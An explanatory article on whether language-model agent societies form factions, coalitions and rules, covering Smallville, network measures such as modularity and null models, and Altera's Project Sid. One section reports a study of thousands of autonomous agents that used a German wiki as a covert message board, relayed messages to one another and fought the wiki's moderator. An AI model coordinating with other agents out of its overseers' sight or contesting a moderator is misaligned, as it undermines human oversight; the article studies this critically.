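# Factions and Coalitions in Large Societies of Language-Model Agents

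## Agent societies, factions and coalitions: the basic ideas

An agent society is a set of AI agents that share a world or an online platform for long enough to affect one another. Each agent runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2023, researchers and companies have built societies of two dozen to many thousands of agents in video games, simulated villages and social networks where only software posts. Several of these researchers and companies have reported that their agents formed groups, picked leaders, passed laws or founded religions without anyone scripting it. How far to believe such a report depends on how the designers built the society and what they mean by words like "faction" or "alliance".

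The usual starting point is *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which ran 25 agents for two game days in a simulated town called Smallville. The researchers began by giving one agent, Isabella, a memory of wanting to throw a Valentine's Day party, and another, Sam, a memory of running for mayor. By the end, thirteen agents knew about the party and eight about the candidacy, and the researchers traced each case to a conversation in the logs. Isabella invited twelve agents and five came. The share of pairs who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 of the 300 possible pairs to about 222. News spread and a few agents coordinated, but these results don't show a faction, because most agents came to know of each other and the town was not dividing into camps. The agents were also very agreeable. Others suggested a Shakespeare reading and a networking event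 for the party, and Isabella rarely said no, though neither suited her character. Park and colleagues attributed this to the training that makes chatbots polite.

"Generative Agents: Interactive Simulacra of Human Behavior" warns in a footnote that phrases such as an agent "going to" a place are shorthand and imply no more agency than an animated Disney character has. The same caution applies to later work that describes agents as agreeing, voting or betraying.

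### How designers build an agent society

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. A program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. On its own, the model does nothing between calls and retains nothing from one call to the next. Everything that makes it look like an inhabitant of a simulated town comes from the code around it, called the harness. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. The harness assembles the prompt, reads the model's answer, carries out any action the answer names, keeps the records and calls the model again.

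Most designers give each agent a persona, a written description of its character, job or interests. In Smallville, each persona was one paragraph. John Lin's described him as a pharmacist who loves his family, thinks his neighbour Sam is kind, and likes to discuss local politics with his colleague Tom. A persona can therefore include a good deal of social structure before the simulation starts. John begins with a friend, a favourable view of Sam, who later becomes a candidate, and a habit of talking about politics.

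Memory is what the harness saves and later puts back into the prompt. Park and colleagues stored every event as a sentence with a time stamp. When an agent had to act, the program scored each stored sentence on three quantities, scaled each to lie between 0 and 1, and added them up:

- recency, which decays by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the program last retrieved the sentence
- importance, a rating from 1 to 10 that the model itself supplies when the event happens
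- relevance, the similarity in meaning between the sentence and the present situation

The top sentences that fitted went into the prompt. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, the model also wrote "reflections", general conclusions drawn from many small events, and the program stored these as memories too. Memory affects group life because an agent cannot return a favour unless the memory of it is in its prompt, and a reflection can sum up a week of small kindnesses as "she is my ally". *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation of agents under survival pressure, uses a simpler design, a plain log of past actions. The reason given is that an earlier, simpler world had already produced rich social dynamics with no more than that.

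Agents can take only the actions that the harness can carry out. Smallville's agents described what they were doing in free text, and code translated the descriptions into movement on a map. Many later worlds instead offer a fixed menu of actions, such as gather, trade, attack, follow, post or vote. If the menu includes "vote", the designers have already decided that voting exists, and the only open question is how the agents use it.

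These parts work in a loop in which the agent observes, the model chooses, the world changes, and the agent observes again. In a turn-based society, every agent acts once before the clock advances. In a real-time society, each agent's loop runs at its own speed, so the world keeps changing while a slow model generates its answer. Smallville ran on time steps. At each step, the program passed an agent what was within its visual range and asked the model whether to continue the day's plan or react.

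*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the model enables behaviour without determining it, much as a brain does. A finding about an agent society therefore applies to the particular combination of model, personas, memory, menu and loop. Changing any of the other four may produce a different society from the same model.

### Factions, coalitions and collective rules

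A faction is a subgroup whose members side with one another more than with outsiders, over time. For example, the members of a singer's fan club are a faction if they defend each other in quarrels with strangers for months, even if they have nothing else in common and aren't trying to get anything from anyone. Owning the same records makes them similar, but doesn't make them a faction. Similarity often leads to factions, though, and sociologists call the tendency to form ties with similar people homophily.

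A coalition is a set of agents that act together to get something they could not get separately. Suppose a nine-seat council needs five votes to pass a budget. Five councillors who dislike each other can form a coalition by agreeing on a budget that gives each of them something and voting for it together, even if the bloc dissolves the next day. Game theorists express this idea as an inequality in which the group can secure more by acting jointly than the sum of what its members could each secure alone. Calling a group a coalition therefore requires identifying what its members gain by acting together.

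A collective rule is a law, norm or office that agents treat as binding on the group. Unlike a deal among some of the councillors, a tax law also binds those who voted against it. If nobody pays the tax and nobody minds, the law is not a collective rule, even though it is written down. The evidence for a collective rule is that an agent complies when it would do better not to, or that others react when someone fails to comply. A convention is looser. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in a *Reply* to critics of their experiments with groups of language models, define it as a shared pattern of behaviour that everyone expects where several options would have served equally well. Driving on the left is the textbook example, at least where no law requires it.

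These can grow into one another. A bloc that votes together for years will probably turn into a faction, and a coalition can pass a law that binds everybody. But one can also exist without the others, and reports on agent societies are often imprecise about which are present. A run in which agents set up a "party" might contain a coalition but no faction, or a list of rules that no agent obeys.

### Role-play and strategy

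In narrative role-play, an agent produces the words of a faction or alliance because they fit the character and the story, whatever the payoffs. The idea builds on *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), which argued that a chatbot is best understood as playing a part. The model continues a text in the way its training text would lead one to expect, and that training text is full of novels and screenplays, so a suitable prompt brings out a stock character such as the rejected lover or the rogue AI. A prompt describing a village with a blacksmith, a food shortage and a stranger at the gate plausibly brings out stock groups such as a guild, a council or a rebellion. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser who has not settled on a character in advance. A chatbot asked to think of an object for a game of twenty questions does not fix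 on one, and if its final answer is regenerated, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier replies. Similarly, an agent that pledges itself to one party might pledge itself to the other if the same moment were rerun. Their argument concerned models before the fine-tuning that turns them into assistants, and they left open how far it carries over to the fine-tuned models that most agent societies use.

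Strategic coalition behaviour is joining, helping, excluding or leaving partners in ways that respond to payoffs and to what the partners do. For example, some partners should leave if the reward for working alone rises, and the others should stop helping a partner that cheats. The definition does not depend on the agents' inner intentions. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) reports a possible example. Its agents played repeated games of Avalon, a board game in which players with secret good or evil roles decide whom to trust with missions. Agents that could remember earlier games used each other's reputations to choose partners, which is a response to what those partners did. However, the rules of Avalon assign the sides and require players to form teams, so the experiment provides evidence about how agents choose partners but little about whether they would form groups unprompted.

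The same transcript can fit both accounts. Suppose an agent in a hungry village writes that it will stand by Ada and gives her two loaves. It may do this because loyal friends in stories do, or because Ada shared her grain last week and can be expected to share again. The log would be the same either way, and telling the two apart would take another run in which Ada had refused to share. Role-play can also do real harm. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a user tricked into sending real money to a real account gets little comfort from learning that the agent was only playing a role. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) goes further, arguing that when an assistant makes plans for a user and then buys things and sends emails, there is little difference between playing the role and doing the real thing. It adds that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory might narrow the gap for needs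 and desires as well.

### Three questions to ask of every case

Behavior that designers supply through a prompt, an assigned role, a goal or a menu of actions is scripted, so finding it later in the logs is not a discovery. The problem is widespread. The September 2026 revision of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audited 576 simulation studies and used six language models to judge the instructions given to agents. The models flagged 50.6% of the instructions as steering the agents more than necessary. This figure is rough, because the models agreed only moderately with human readers on a sample of 33 simulations and tended to flag ordinary personality descriptions. Some cases are blatant, however. One study of fake news told agents in the prompt to show confirmation bias, then reported that they did. When the auditors deleted that instruction, the share of agents who believed the fake news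 fell from 56% to 33%.

Evidence of a faction or coalition can come from what agents say, their ties to one another, or what they give up for the group. Words are the easiest to produce. In one sample from Smallville, John tells a visiting reporter that he, Yuriko and Tom have all agreed to vote for Sam. In another, Tom tells Isabella that he doesn't like Sam and finds him out of touch. The samples may come from different days or runs, but a reader with only John's sentence would have counted a bloc of three. Ties are records of who replies to, follows or gives to whom. Researchers can search them for clusters, but they need to compare the result with a null model, a randomised version of the same data. Sacrifices of food, money, safety or time for the group are the strongest evidence. Words and acts differed at Isabella's party, where four of the seven invited agents who stayed away told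 the researchers that they were interested in coming.

Smallville has no comparison that rules out a simpler explanation for its group results. Park and colleagues ran ablations, meaning tests with part of the design removed, but only on how believable single agents sounded in interviews. They took agents from the end of a full two-day run, blocked their access to reflections, then to plans as well, then to all stored memories, and compared the answers. They never reran the town without memory or reflection to see whether the party still took place.

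Agents can be much less likely to take sides when they have to infer relationships from conversation than when the prompt lists them. *The PIMMUR Principles* repeated an experiment that had tested whether groups of three agents settle into "balanced" patterns, such as two friends against a common enemy. When the prompt listed who was whose friend, 60.7% of the trios ended up balanced. When agents had to work this out from conversation, 34.4% did, and an agent whose two friends were enemies of each other typically remarked on the awkwardness and kept both. Much of the side-taking had come from the prompt, in which the models could recognise a textbook theory.

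Flint Ashery and his co-authors found that when agents met in random pairs and scored by choosing the same name for something, the whole population drifted towards one name. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models recognise the game from their training data and recall how it ends. Both accounts predict convergence, so convergence alone can't settle the question. The *Reply* has better evidence from an intervention. When the experimenters added a small minority of agents that always used a rival name, the population abandoned its established one. Agents recalling a memorised ending should have kept the established name. The result shows that the agents were responding to one another, which is the more important point for studying groups. Training data may still have played a part, since a model may well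 have learned from text to copy whatever its recent partners did.

An invented example illustrates the questions. Thirty agents live in a simulated mountain village, and ten of them have "miner" in their personas. On the third day one miner proposes a Miners' Guild. The other nine accept with enthusiasm, write a charter, elect a guildmaster and promise to pay dues and to share ore with fellow members first. Miners give 31% of their spare ore to other miners both before and after the founding. Random giving would produce the same figure, since nine of the 29 possible recipients are miners. No one pays dues, and no one complains about it.

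The designers supplied the shared occupation and the village setting, but not the guild. The only evidence for the guild is what the agents said, and the before-and-after comparison shows no change. The simplest explanation is that a model given ten miners and a village wrote what such stories usually contain. By the definitions above, the guild is not a faction, because its members favour each other no more than expected by chance. It is not a coalition, because they obtained nothing together, and its dues are not a collective rule, because they bind nobody.

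If the miners instead turned down a trader who offered a fifth more for their ore than the guild did, they would be giving up money to stay with the guild, and it would be fair to start calling them a faction. This would still not show strategy, because an agent whose persona reads "loyal guildsman" might refuse the trader at any price, even after the guild had stopped doing anything for it. To test for strategy, the experimenters would have to vary the trader's price, or have the guildmaster embezzle the dues, and see who leaves.

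## How factions are measured in an agent society

The miners' guild was easy to judge because everybody knew who the miners were and the chance figure of 31% came from a simple division. In most agent societies, researchers have no list of members, only a log of thousands of messages, votes or trades. They have to find out whether the log contains groups before they can study what those groups do. They usually turn the log into a network, use an algorithm to divide the network into groups, and compare the result with what chance would produce. Each step involves a choice that can make a faction appear where none exists or hide a real one.

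### From a log to a graph

In an interaction graph, each node is an agent and each link records an interaction between two agents. A node's degree is the number of links it has. Links can have a direction (A replied to B) and a weight (A replied to B eleven times).

Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, built a graph of replies on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Each comment became a link from its author to the author of the comment or post it directly answered. They dropped replies to oneself and counted repeated replies as extra weight. Before looking for groups, they ignored the direction of links, so one reply each way between A and B became a single link of weight two.

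This method doesn't use the content of the comments, so two agents who insult each other forty times get a much stronger link than two who agree once. If two camps on a forum spend all their time fighting each other, the reply graph will probably show them as one close-knit group. Follows are less often hostile, but they take no effort, and an agent may follow whatever accounts the platform shows it.

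Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, ran the same fifty-agent world ten times and defined contact broadly. Two agents count as in contact during a given hour if one messages, mentions or reads the other. This makes sense for studying influence, since an agent can pick up an idea from a post without replying to it, but such contact is weak evidence of loyalty.

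Members of a faction take sides together, so the best links between agents record side-taking. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used votes. Their link from A to B is the number of times B's next vote matched the one A had just sent it, divided by the number of contacts so that a pair doesn't look closer merely because it talks more. Gifts are better still, because the giver loses something, but in a village where agents can trade only with their neighbours, a graph of gifts will mostly show who lives near whom. A language model can also code each exchange as friendly or hostile, but the result then depends on a second model's judgement.

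### Scoring a division: modularity

Once there is a graph, researchers need a way to score a proposed division into groups. The standard score is modularity, written Q. It is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share that would fall there if the same agents had made the same number of links at random:

Q = (1/2m) × Σ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m), summed over all pairs i, j in the same group

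Here m is the number of links in the graph, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if agents i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, and kᵢ is the number of links agent i has. The sum counts each pair in both orders, which is why the formula uses 2m.

The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is approximately the number of links expected between agents i and j by chance. If every link were cut in the middle, there would be 2m loose ends, kᵢ of them attached to agent i. If the ends were then rejoined at random, each of i's kᵢ ends would meet one of j's with a probability of about kⱼ/2m. Two very talkative agents therefore need more contact than two quiet ones to count as unusually close.

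Adding up the terms group by group gives a form that is easier to use by hand:

Q = Σ (L/m − (d/2m)²), summed over groups

L is the number of links inside the group and d is the sum of its members' degrees.

In an example society of six agents, A, B and C all talk to each other, D, E and F all talk to each other, and C also talks to D. This gives two triangles joined by one link, with seven links in all. Six of the seven links (86%) lie inside a triangle. The agents in each triangle have 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 of the 14 link ends, so rejoining the ends at random would put 50% of links inside a triangle. Modularity (Q) is the difference between these two shares, 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36. Treating all six agents as one group gives Q = 0, because every link would lie inside it even if the links were random. Wrongly grouping C with D, E and F lowers Q to 0.12.

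### How the Louvain algorithm finds groups

There are 203 ways to divide six agents into groups, so a computer can try them all. For sixty agents this is hopeless, and researchers use algorithms that look for a good division without guaranteeing the best one. The most popular is the Louvain method, from *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (2008). It works like this:

1. Put every node in a group of its own.
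2. Take the nodes one at a time. For each node, work out how Q would change if it joined the group of each of its neighbours, and make the best of these moves if it raises Q.
3. Keep going round the nodes until no single move raises Q.
4. Shrink each group to a single node. The link between two of the new nodes gets the total weight of the links between the two old groups.
5. Repeat from step 2 on the smaller network, and stop when Q no longer rises.

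In the example, Q starts at −0.17, because no link lies inside a group yet. A moves first and joins B. C then joins them, because that raises Q by 0.16, while joining D across the bridge would raise it by only 0.05. D, E and F end up together in the same way. The algorithm then shrinks each triangle to a node and tests whether to merge the two. Merging them would lower Q from 0.36 to 0, so the algorithm stops.

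The groups that a community detection algorithm finds can depend on the order in which it visits the nodes, according to *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (2015). This hardly matters with six agents, but with thousands, two runs on the same log can put the same agent in different groups. It's therefore sensible to run the algorithm many times and trust only the groups that recur.

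A more serious problem with modularity itself is that maximising Q misses groups below a certain size. *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* describes this known "resolution limit" and uses a ring of 30 cliques as its test case. Every member of a clique is linked to every other member, and a single link joins each clique to the next. The right answer is 30 groups, but the division with the highest Q merges the cliques in pairs. With five members per clique, Q is 0.876 for 30 separate cliques and 0.888 for 15 pairs.

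This network has 330 links, and each clique has 22 of the 660 link ends. If the ends were rejoined at random, two neighbouring cliques would share 22 × 22/660 ≈ 0.73 links on average. They actually share one, so merging them raises Q. In a large agent society with many five-member guilds, the analysis could report two guilds as one faction because of a single conversation between them.

### Comparing the groups with chance

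Louvain returns groups even when a network has no factions. Suppose thirty agents sit in a ring and each talks only to its two neighbours. There are no factions, since every agent has the same position in the network. But if you cut the ring into six arcs of five agents, 24 of the 30 links lie inside an arc, and the modularity is Q = 0.8 − 0.17 = 0.63, far above that of the two triangles. Sparse random networks can also score high, because a network with few links can usually be divided into groups by cutting very few of them.

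Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) stress in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, a study of coordinated accounts on social media, that high modularity is not evidence of communities. Alisch and colleagues report an average modularity (Q) of 0.43 for their ten worlds and call this typical of human social networks, but a random network with as few links might score about as high.

This is why researchers need a null model. The usual choice for a graph is degree-preserving rewiring. A program picks two links at random, say A–B and E–F, and swaps their ends to make A–E and B–F. It skips any swap that would link an agent to itself or duplicate an existing link. After many swaps, every agent has as many links as before, but with random partners. In the two-triangle example, this one swap breaks up the groups, and the best division of the new graph scores 0.12.

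The researchers make hundreds of such copies, run the same community detection on each, and compare the real Q with the results. Hou and Ji express the gap as a z-score, which is the real Q minus the copies' average Q, divided by the copies' standard deviation. If a real network scored 0.43 and the copies averaged 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.01, z would be 3. Such a network would very likely have some group structure, but it would be only slightly more divided than expected by chance, so calling it a society split into factions would be an exaggeration.

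Results depend heavily on which features the null model preserves. Alisch and colleagues found 56 pairs of agents that settled into steady contact in at least three of their ten worlds. If every pair were equally likely to do so, the expected number would be 29.5, and 56 would look like strong evidence that particular agents seek each other out. When they instead kept each agent's number of steady partners and scrambled who the partners were, the expected number was 53.3. Nearly all of the surplus over 29.5 came from some agents being sociable in every world. A real surplus remained only among pairs that recurred in four or more worlds.

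Degree-preserving rewiring doesn't control for shared topics. If ten agents have "miner" in their personas, they will probably all reply to posts about mining, and so to each other, and the reply graph will show a tight cluster of ten even if they don't care about one another.

Iannucci and colleagues tested how much the choice of null model affects the detection of coordination, using 26 information operations that had already been identified. For seven kinds of action, such as sharing a link or using a hashtag, they asked whether pairs of accounts acted on the same item suspiciously close together in time. All four of their null models kept what each account did and randomised when it did it. The loosest spread the times evenly over the whole period. The strictest drew them from the times at which all accounts had acted on that item, so that two accounts reacting to the same viral post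 wouldn't count as coordinated. The signal was strong enough for a fast test to detect in 84% of cases under the loosest model and 36% under the strictest.

A stricter null model can also miss real coordination. The strictest one missed some because often only two accounts in the sample had touched an item, and redrawing their times from each other's can't reveal anything unusual. For an agent society, a reasonable approach is to report the result under several null models, including one that compares agents only with others who saw the same posts.

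Even a significant result may point to the wrong group. In 51 cases, under a null model that preserved each account's daily rhythm, the known operation was below the theoretical limit of what any test could reliably detect. The algorithm still found a group significantly denser than chance in 47 of them, but only 15 of the 51 groups it returned matched the real operation better than a randomly chosen group would have.

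### Matching groups to known labels

Sometimes the researchers know in advance what might divide the agents, such as their jobs, their teams or the models they run on. They can then test whether the graph follows these labels by label permutation. The graph stays as it is, and a program shuffles the labels among the agents, keeping the number of agents with each label the same. Del Giudice and colleagues do this for a ratio, the average agreement between agents with the same label divided by the average agreement between agents with different ones. They shuffle 1,000 times and compute

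p = (1 + number of shuffles with a ratio at least as high as the real one) / (1,000 + 1)

Adding the ones counts the real arrangement as one of the possible arrangements, so p can't go below about 0.001.

Suppose that A, B and C in the example wear red badges and D, E and F wear blue ones, so that the badges match the triangles perfectly. There are only 20 ways to give six agents three red and three blue badges, and two of these match perfectly (the other has the colours reversed), so p can't go below about 0.1. Even a perfect split in one society this small isn't convincing, which is a good reason to run many. Del Giudice and colleagues ran 50 for each setting and combined the results.

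Adjusted mutual information, or AMI, compares two ways of dividing the same agents, here the groups that Louvain found and the groups that the labels define. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, by which knowing an agent's detected group reduces your uncertainty about its label. On its own it is misleading, because some overlap always arises by luck, and an algorithm that put every agent in a group of its own would get the maximum score. AMI corrects for this by subtracting the overlap that random groups of the same sizes would have on average:

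AMI = (MI − expected MI) / (average entropy of the two divisions − expected MI)

Entropy is the uncertainty about an agent's group before you know anything about the agent, which is one bit for two groups of equal size. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) is 1 if the two divisions of agents into groups are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

If C and D swap badges, each triangle has two badges of one colour and one of the other. With groups this small, matching two out of three is no better than chance. The mutual information is 0.08 bits, but random badges would give 0.17 on average, so AMI is −0.11.

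AMI and the agreement ratio can disagree, for instance when agents slightly prefer their own kind but don't form distinct communities. Del Giudice and colleagues therefore apply two tests to each measure, correct for running four tests, and report factions only if all four pass. All their settings with visible labels met this standard, and no others did.

### Checking that the groups last

A faction also has to persist. One way to check is to cut the log into periods, run community detection on each, and compute the adjusted mutual information (AMI) between the groups in consecutive periods. An AMI close to zero means the groups are re-forming from scratch each period.

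Alisch and colleagues did something similar with pairs of agents, dividing each run into hours and calling a pair "sustained" once it had been in contact for seven hours in a row. They chose seven because a pair's chance of further contact rose with each consecutive hour and levelled off near 90% at seven. Choosing a threshold from the data it will be applied to is risky, so they repeated the analysis with thresholds from four to ten hours. They found a surplus of pairs that recurred in four or more worlds at every threshold from five to ten hours, but not at four.

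Because reading counts as contact, an agent that reads another's posts for seven hours in a row would seem to form a sustained pair with it, even if the other never replies. A persistent tie is more than a momentary accident, but whether it amounts to loyalty depends on what the links record.

### A test that went wrong

In 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a small German wiki as an improvised message board. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) tested whether these agents had coordinated. Murtuza collected pairs of edits made close together in time on the same page, counted how many pairs came from two different agents, then shuffled the agents' names and counted again. The result, p ≈ 0.0005, looks like strong evidence of coordination and matched what the people who discovered the episode had described.

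It was wrong because his program, when building the list, had already thrown out the pairs in which both edits came from the same agent. All 2,286,667 pairs on the list were therefore between different agents, so the count was the highest possible. Any shuffle gives some pairs the same name twice, so the shuffled counts had to be lower, whatever the agents had done. The p-value was 1/2,001, the lowest that 2,000 shuffles can produce. Murtuza says he found the error by accident, when he noticed that the count and the total were the same number.

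Murtuza then built the list without looking at the names, and restricted it to agents with at least five edits. Of 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (89%) came from different agents, but shuffling the names gave even more. The result was still significant (p ≈ 0.001), but in the opposite direction, because agents tended to make several edits in a row to the same page. This doesn't mean that they never cooperated, since Murtuza classified 4,320 edits, almost a third of the total, as messages between agents. The test mostly measured single agents building long pages of links. He also warns that with 606 agents it has little power to detect moderate coordination.

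The circular list was one of four pitfalls in his first analysis. Another was that each edit got only one label, from the first rule it matched. The rule for "coordination" was broad and came early, so rarer kinds of behaviour, such as adapting after a deletion, got a count of zero. He also searched for messages using general words like "send" and "reply", which found only 33 edits. Searching for terms the agents actually used, such as "relay", "cohort" and "R3 confirmed", raised the number to 4,320.

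Faulty links between the data files also produced false zeros. Page names had a prefix in one file but not in another, so none of the 5,217 recorded deletions matched a page. After the fix, 3,969 of them matched. His program also discarded some valid timestamps without warning, and it dropped agents with few edits before looking for the behaviour those agents were most likely to show.

The remaining problem was pages that nearly everyone edits, such as the front page. Adding just eight of them raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513, so the pairs they added far outnumbered the rest. Murtuza first removed these pages completely, but the agents and the wiki's moderator had fought hardest on the front page, so he later excluded them only from the pair test and the network analysis.

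His checklist for similar studies has eight points:

1. Build the list of candidate pairs without using the labels you want to test.
2. Use a two-sided test, and say which direction the result goes in.
3. Let an event have several labels at once, and report how often they occur together.
4. Look for each behaviour in the full data first, and filter out agents afterwards.
5. Find the places that everyone visits, and exclude them only from the analyses that they distort.
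6. Treat keyword rules as rough signals, and have a person read a sample of the matches, especially the doubtful kinds.
7. When you join files, look at actual matched values as well as the match rate, and state the timestamp format explicitly.
8. Go through every column of every file before you decide that something can't be recovered.

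## Project Sid: towns, taxes and a religion in Minecraft

In November 2024 Altera, a start-up that wanted to build "digital humans", published *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker et al., 2024), a report on agent societies in Minecraft, an open-world video game in which players dig up materials, craft tools and try to survive. The team wanted to measure progress towards an "AI civilization", and reported that its agents took up jobs, obeyed and amended a tax law, and spread a religion. The best agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is several generations behind the models of 2026, so the results are dated. The experiments include ablations and one very good control, but no null model and no search for groups.

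Project Sid's publicity went well beyond its data. In September 2024 Altera's co-founder Robert Yang announced simulations of more than 1,000 agents with "emergent economy, culture, religion, and government", in a post that Dataconomy (2024) reproduced. MIT Technology Review, as quoted in Robophilosophy's *Human Stuff from AI Characters*, wrote that the agents developed specialist roles "with no further inputs from their human creators". Ahn and colleagues ran more than 1,000 agents at once, but the Minecraft server couldn't keep up and agents sometimes stopped responding. The largest run they analysed had 500 agents.

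### Ten modules and one controller

An agent that uses separate model calls to chat and act can contradict itself. Ahn and colleagues give an example in which Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Abby's chat call answers "Sure thing!" while her action call picks "explore", and Bob may then start mining with a pickaxe he doesn't have. Such mistakes spread through a group because one agent's false statement enters the prompts of the agents that hear it. Running every step in sequence would avoid some of these mistakes, but an agent that has to finish planning before it can react is too slow for a real-time game.

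Altera's design, PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration), runs ten modules at the same time and at different speeds. One stores and retrieves memories. Others compare an action's expected result with its actual one, summarize what other agents seem to want, generate goals, talk, or carry out skills such as mining. Every module reads from and writes to a shared record of the agent's state. A Cognitive Controller receives selected information from that record, makes the high-level decisions and broadcasts them to the other modules. The talking module has to follow these decisions, so an agent that promises a pickaxe has usually decided to give one.

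The filter also lets the designers set how sociable the agents are. Ahn and colleagues note that always letting social information through to the controller can make agents highly sociable. Yang confirmed to the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell (2025), in *'Digital humans' in a virtual world*, that Altera prompts its agents to be pro-social. According to Altera's *What is Project Sid?*, agents that pursued their own goals and talked little made the fastest technical progress but failed at tasks that needed cooperation, so the company made them attend to social influence as well. The friendliness of these towns was therefore partly a design choice, and their lack of feuds is weak evidence of how agents behave when they aren't prompted to be pro-social.

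Altera supplied very different amounts of structure in its four main social experiments:

| Experiment | Size and length | What Altera supplied | What it left to the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendships | 50 agents, over 4 hours | A distinct personality for each agent | Whom to talk to and what to think of them |
| Jobs | 30 agents, 20 minutes | A village goal, identical traits, the locations of resources | Who took which job |
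| Taxes | 29 agents, 20 minutes | A 20% tax law, collection times, a voting system, an election manager, three influencers | How much to pay, what to propose, how to vote |
| Topics and religion | 500 agents, 2.5 hours | Six named towns, random personalities, 20 priests with a creed | Which topics each town favoured, who took up the priests' words |

### Friendships among fifty agents

Ahn and colleagues first tested whether an agent's opinion of others changes what it does. They gave a chef a limited stock of food to hand out to four hungry characters who liked him to different degrees. Over six runs, the chef favoured the characters he thought valued him most. This favouritism showed in his actions, but it required no sacrifice, since his task was to give the food away and he only had to choose who got it.

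They then placed 50 agents with different personalities in a Minecraft world for more than four hours, or twelve days of game time. Each agent kept written summaries of the others, and a language model scored these summaries from 0 (hate) to 10 (love). The scores form a directed graph, in which a link from A to B shows how A feels about B. The researchers also applied the scoring prompt to each agent's list of traits to get its "true likeability", and asked how closely other agents' opinions tracked it.

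Among agents that at least five others had an opinion of, the correlation between true likeability and esteem was 0.81 with the social modules and 0.62 without them. Each extra point of likeability brought 0.37 more points of esteem with the modules and 0.16 without. When agents with as few as one observer are included, the correlations are closer, at 0.65 and 0.61, but esteem still rises twice as fast with the modules.

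Ahn and colleagues conclude that the social modules deepened both positive and negative relationships. Their regression lines suggest that the modules mostly deepened positive ones. When extended to the ends of the scale, the lines with and without the modules both predict a score of about 4.3 for an agent with a likeability of 0. For an agent with a likeability of 10, they predict 8.1 with the modules and 5.9 without.

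The experiment shows that agents came to agree on who was pleasant. In a town with two factions, an agent's rating would instead depend on whom you asked, with friends giving it an 8 and rivals a 2. A single perceived-likeability score for each agent hides this split, because the 8s and 2s would average out to a mediocre score. To settle whether factions formed, researchers could run community detection on the graph's positive links and compare the result with a null model that keeps each agent's overall popularity, but Ahn and colleagues report no such search. They report that introverts attracted fewer links than extroverts, and that feelings were usually but not always mutual.

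### Jobs in a village of thirty

In the jobs experiment, all 30 agents started in the same village with the same traits, including a preference for working alone. Their shared goal was to survive together and create an efficient village. Every five to ten seconds, each agent received a prompt containing its current subgoal and a summary of what the others were doing, and decided whether to change the subgoal. After the run, GPT-4o inferred jobs from each agent's subgoals in sets of five. For example, it classified an agent as a farmer based on five versions of "focus on farming to ensure a stable food supply".

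Agents in the villages became farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths without being assigned those jobs, and most kept them. When the researchers removed the social-awareness module, which let agents form profiles of one another, the agents' jobs became much more alike and they didn't stick to them. This is likely because identical agents with identical goals tend to write identical plans, and an agent has a reason to go mining only when it sees that many others are already farming.

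Other parts of the result were closer to scripted. The prompt told agents to keep the same subgoal unless they had none or had already achieved it. This instruction must have helped keep jobs stable, though it can't be the whole explanation if the agents without social awareness had it too. The prompt also forbade agents to become builders, although GPT-4o still labelled some of them that way. The range of jobs depended on the village's goal. When Altera changed the goal to a military society, scouts and strategists appeared, and an artistic village had curators and collectors.

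Ahn and colleagues also found that agents' actions differed by job: artists picked flowers, farmers gathered seeds and guards crafted fences. The researchers take this as evidence that roles strongly determine actions. But GPT-4o inferred each agent's job from the same subgoals that guided its actions, so the match mainly shows that agents carried out their plans, which earlier agents often failed to do. The job labels are also loose. An agent who planned an automated farm counted as an engineer, and the researchers note that "farmer" would have been just as correct.

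Thirty agents who divide up the work for one shared goal look more like a single team than a set of factions. Ahn and colleagues did not measure whether farmers were more likely to trade with, defend or agree with a fellow farmer than a miner, so these results don't show that the farmers were a faction.

### A tax vote with only one side

The tax experiment comes closest to politics. Its society had 25 constituents, who paid taxes and voted, three influencers, and an election manager in a remote location. Each run lasted 20 minutes:

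1. For the first ten minutes, the constitution set a tax of 20%. Every two minutes, agents received a signal to deposit part of their inventory in a community chest within 20 seconds.
2. At five minutes, constituents and influencers gave their opinions of the constitution.
3. At six minutes, the election manager turned these opinions into amendments.
4. At seven minutes, the constituents voted yes, no or abstain on each amendment, and by eight minutes the system had counted the votes.
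5. At ten minutes, all agents received the new constitution, and five more tax seasons followed.

Ahn and colleagues ran four simulations with anti-tax influencers and four with pro-tax influencers. Before the vote, constituents paid about 20% whichever kind of influencer they had. In one anti-tax run, the new constitution cut the rate to 5–10% and average payments fell to 9%. With pro-tax influencers, payments went up.

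They then repeated the experiment with a frozen constitution, which kept the tax rate at 20% whatever the agents proposed, and payments stayed constant. This is the best control in the report, because it tests whether the influencers lowered payments by persuading agents directly or by getting the law changed. Direct persuasion should have lowered payments even under the old law, but they fell only when the text of the law changed. In further runs without the social, goal and grounding modules, payments rose after the amendment under both kinds of influencer, so the direction of the campaign no longer mattered.

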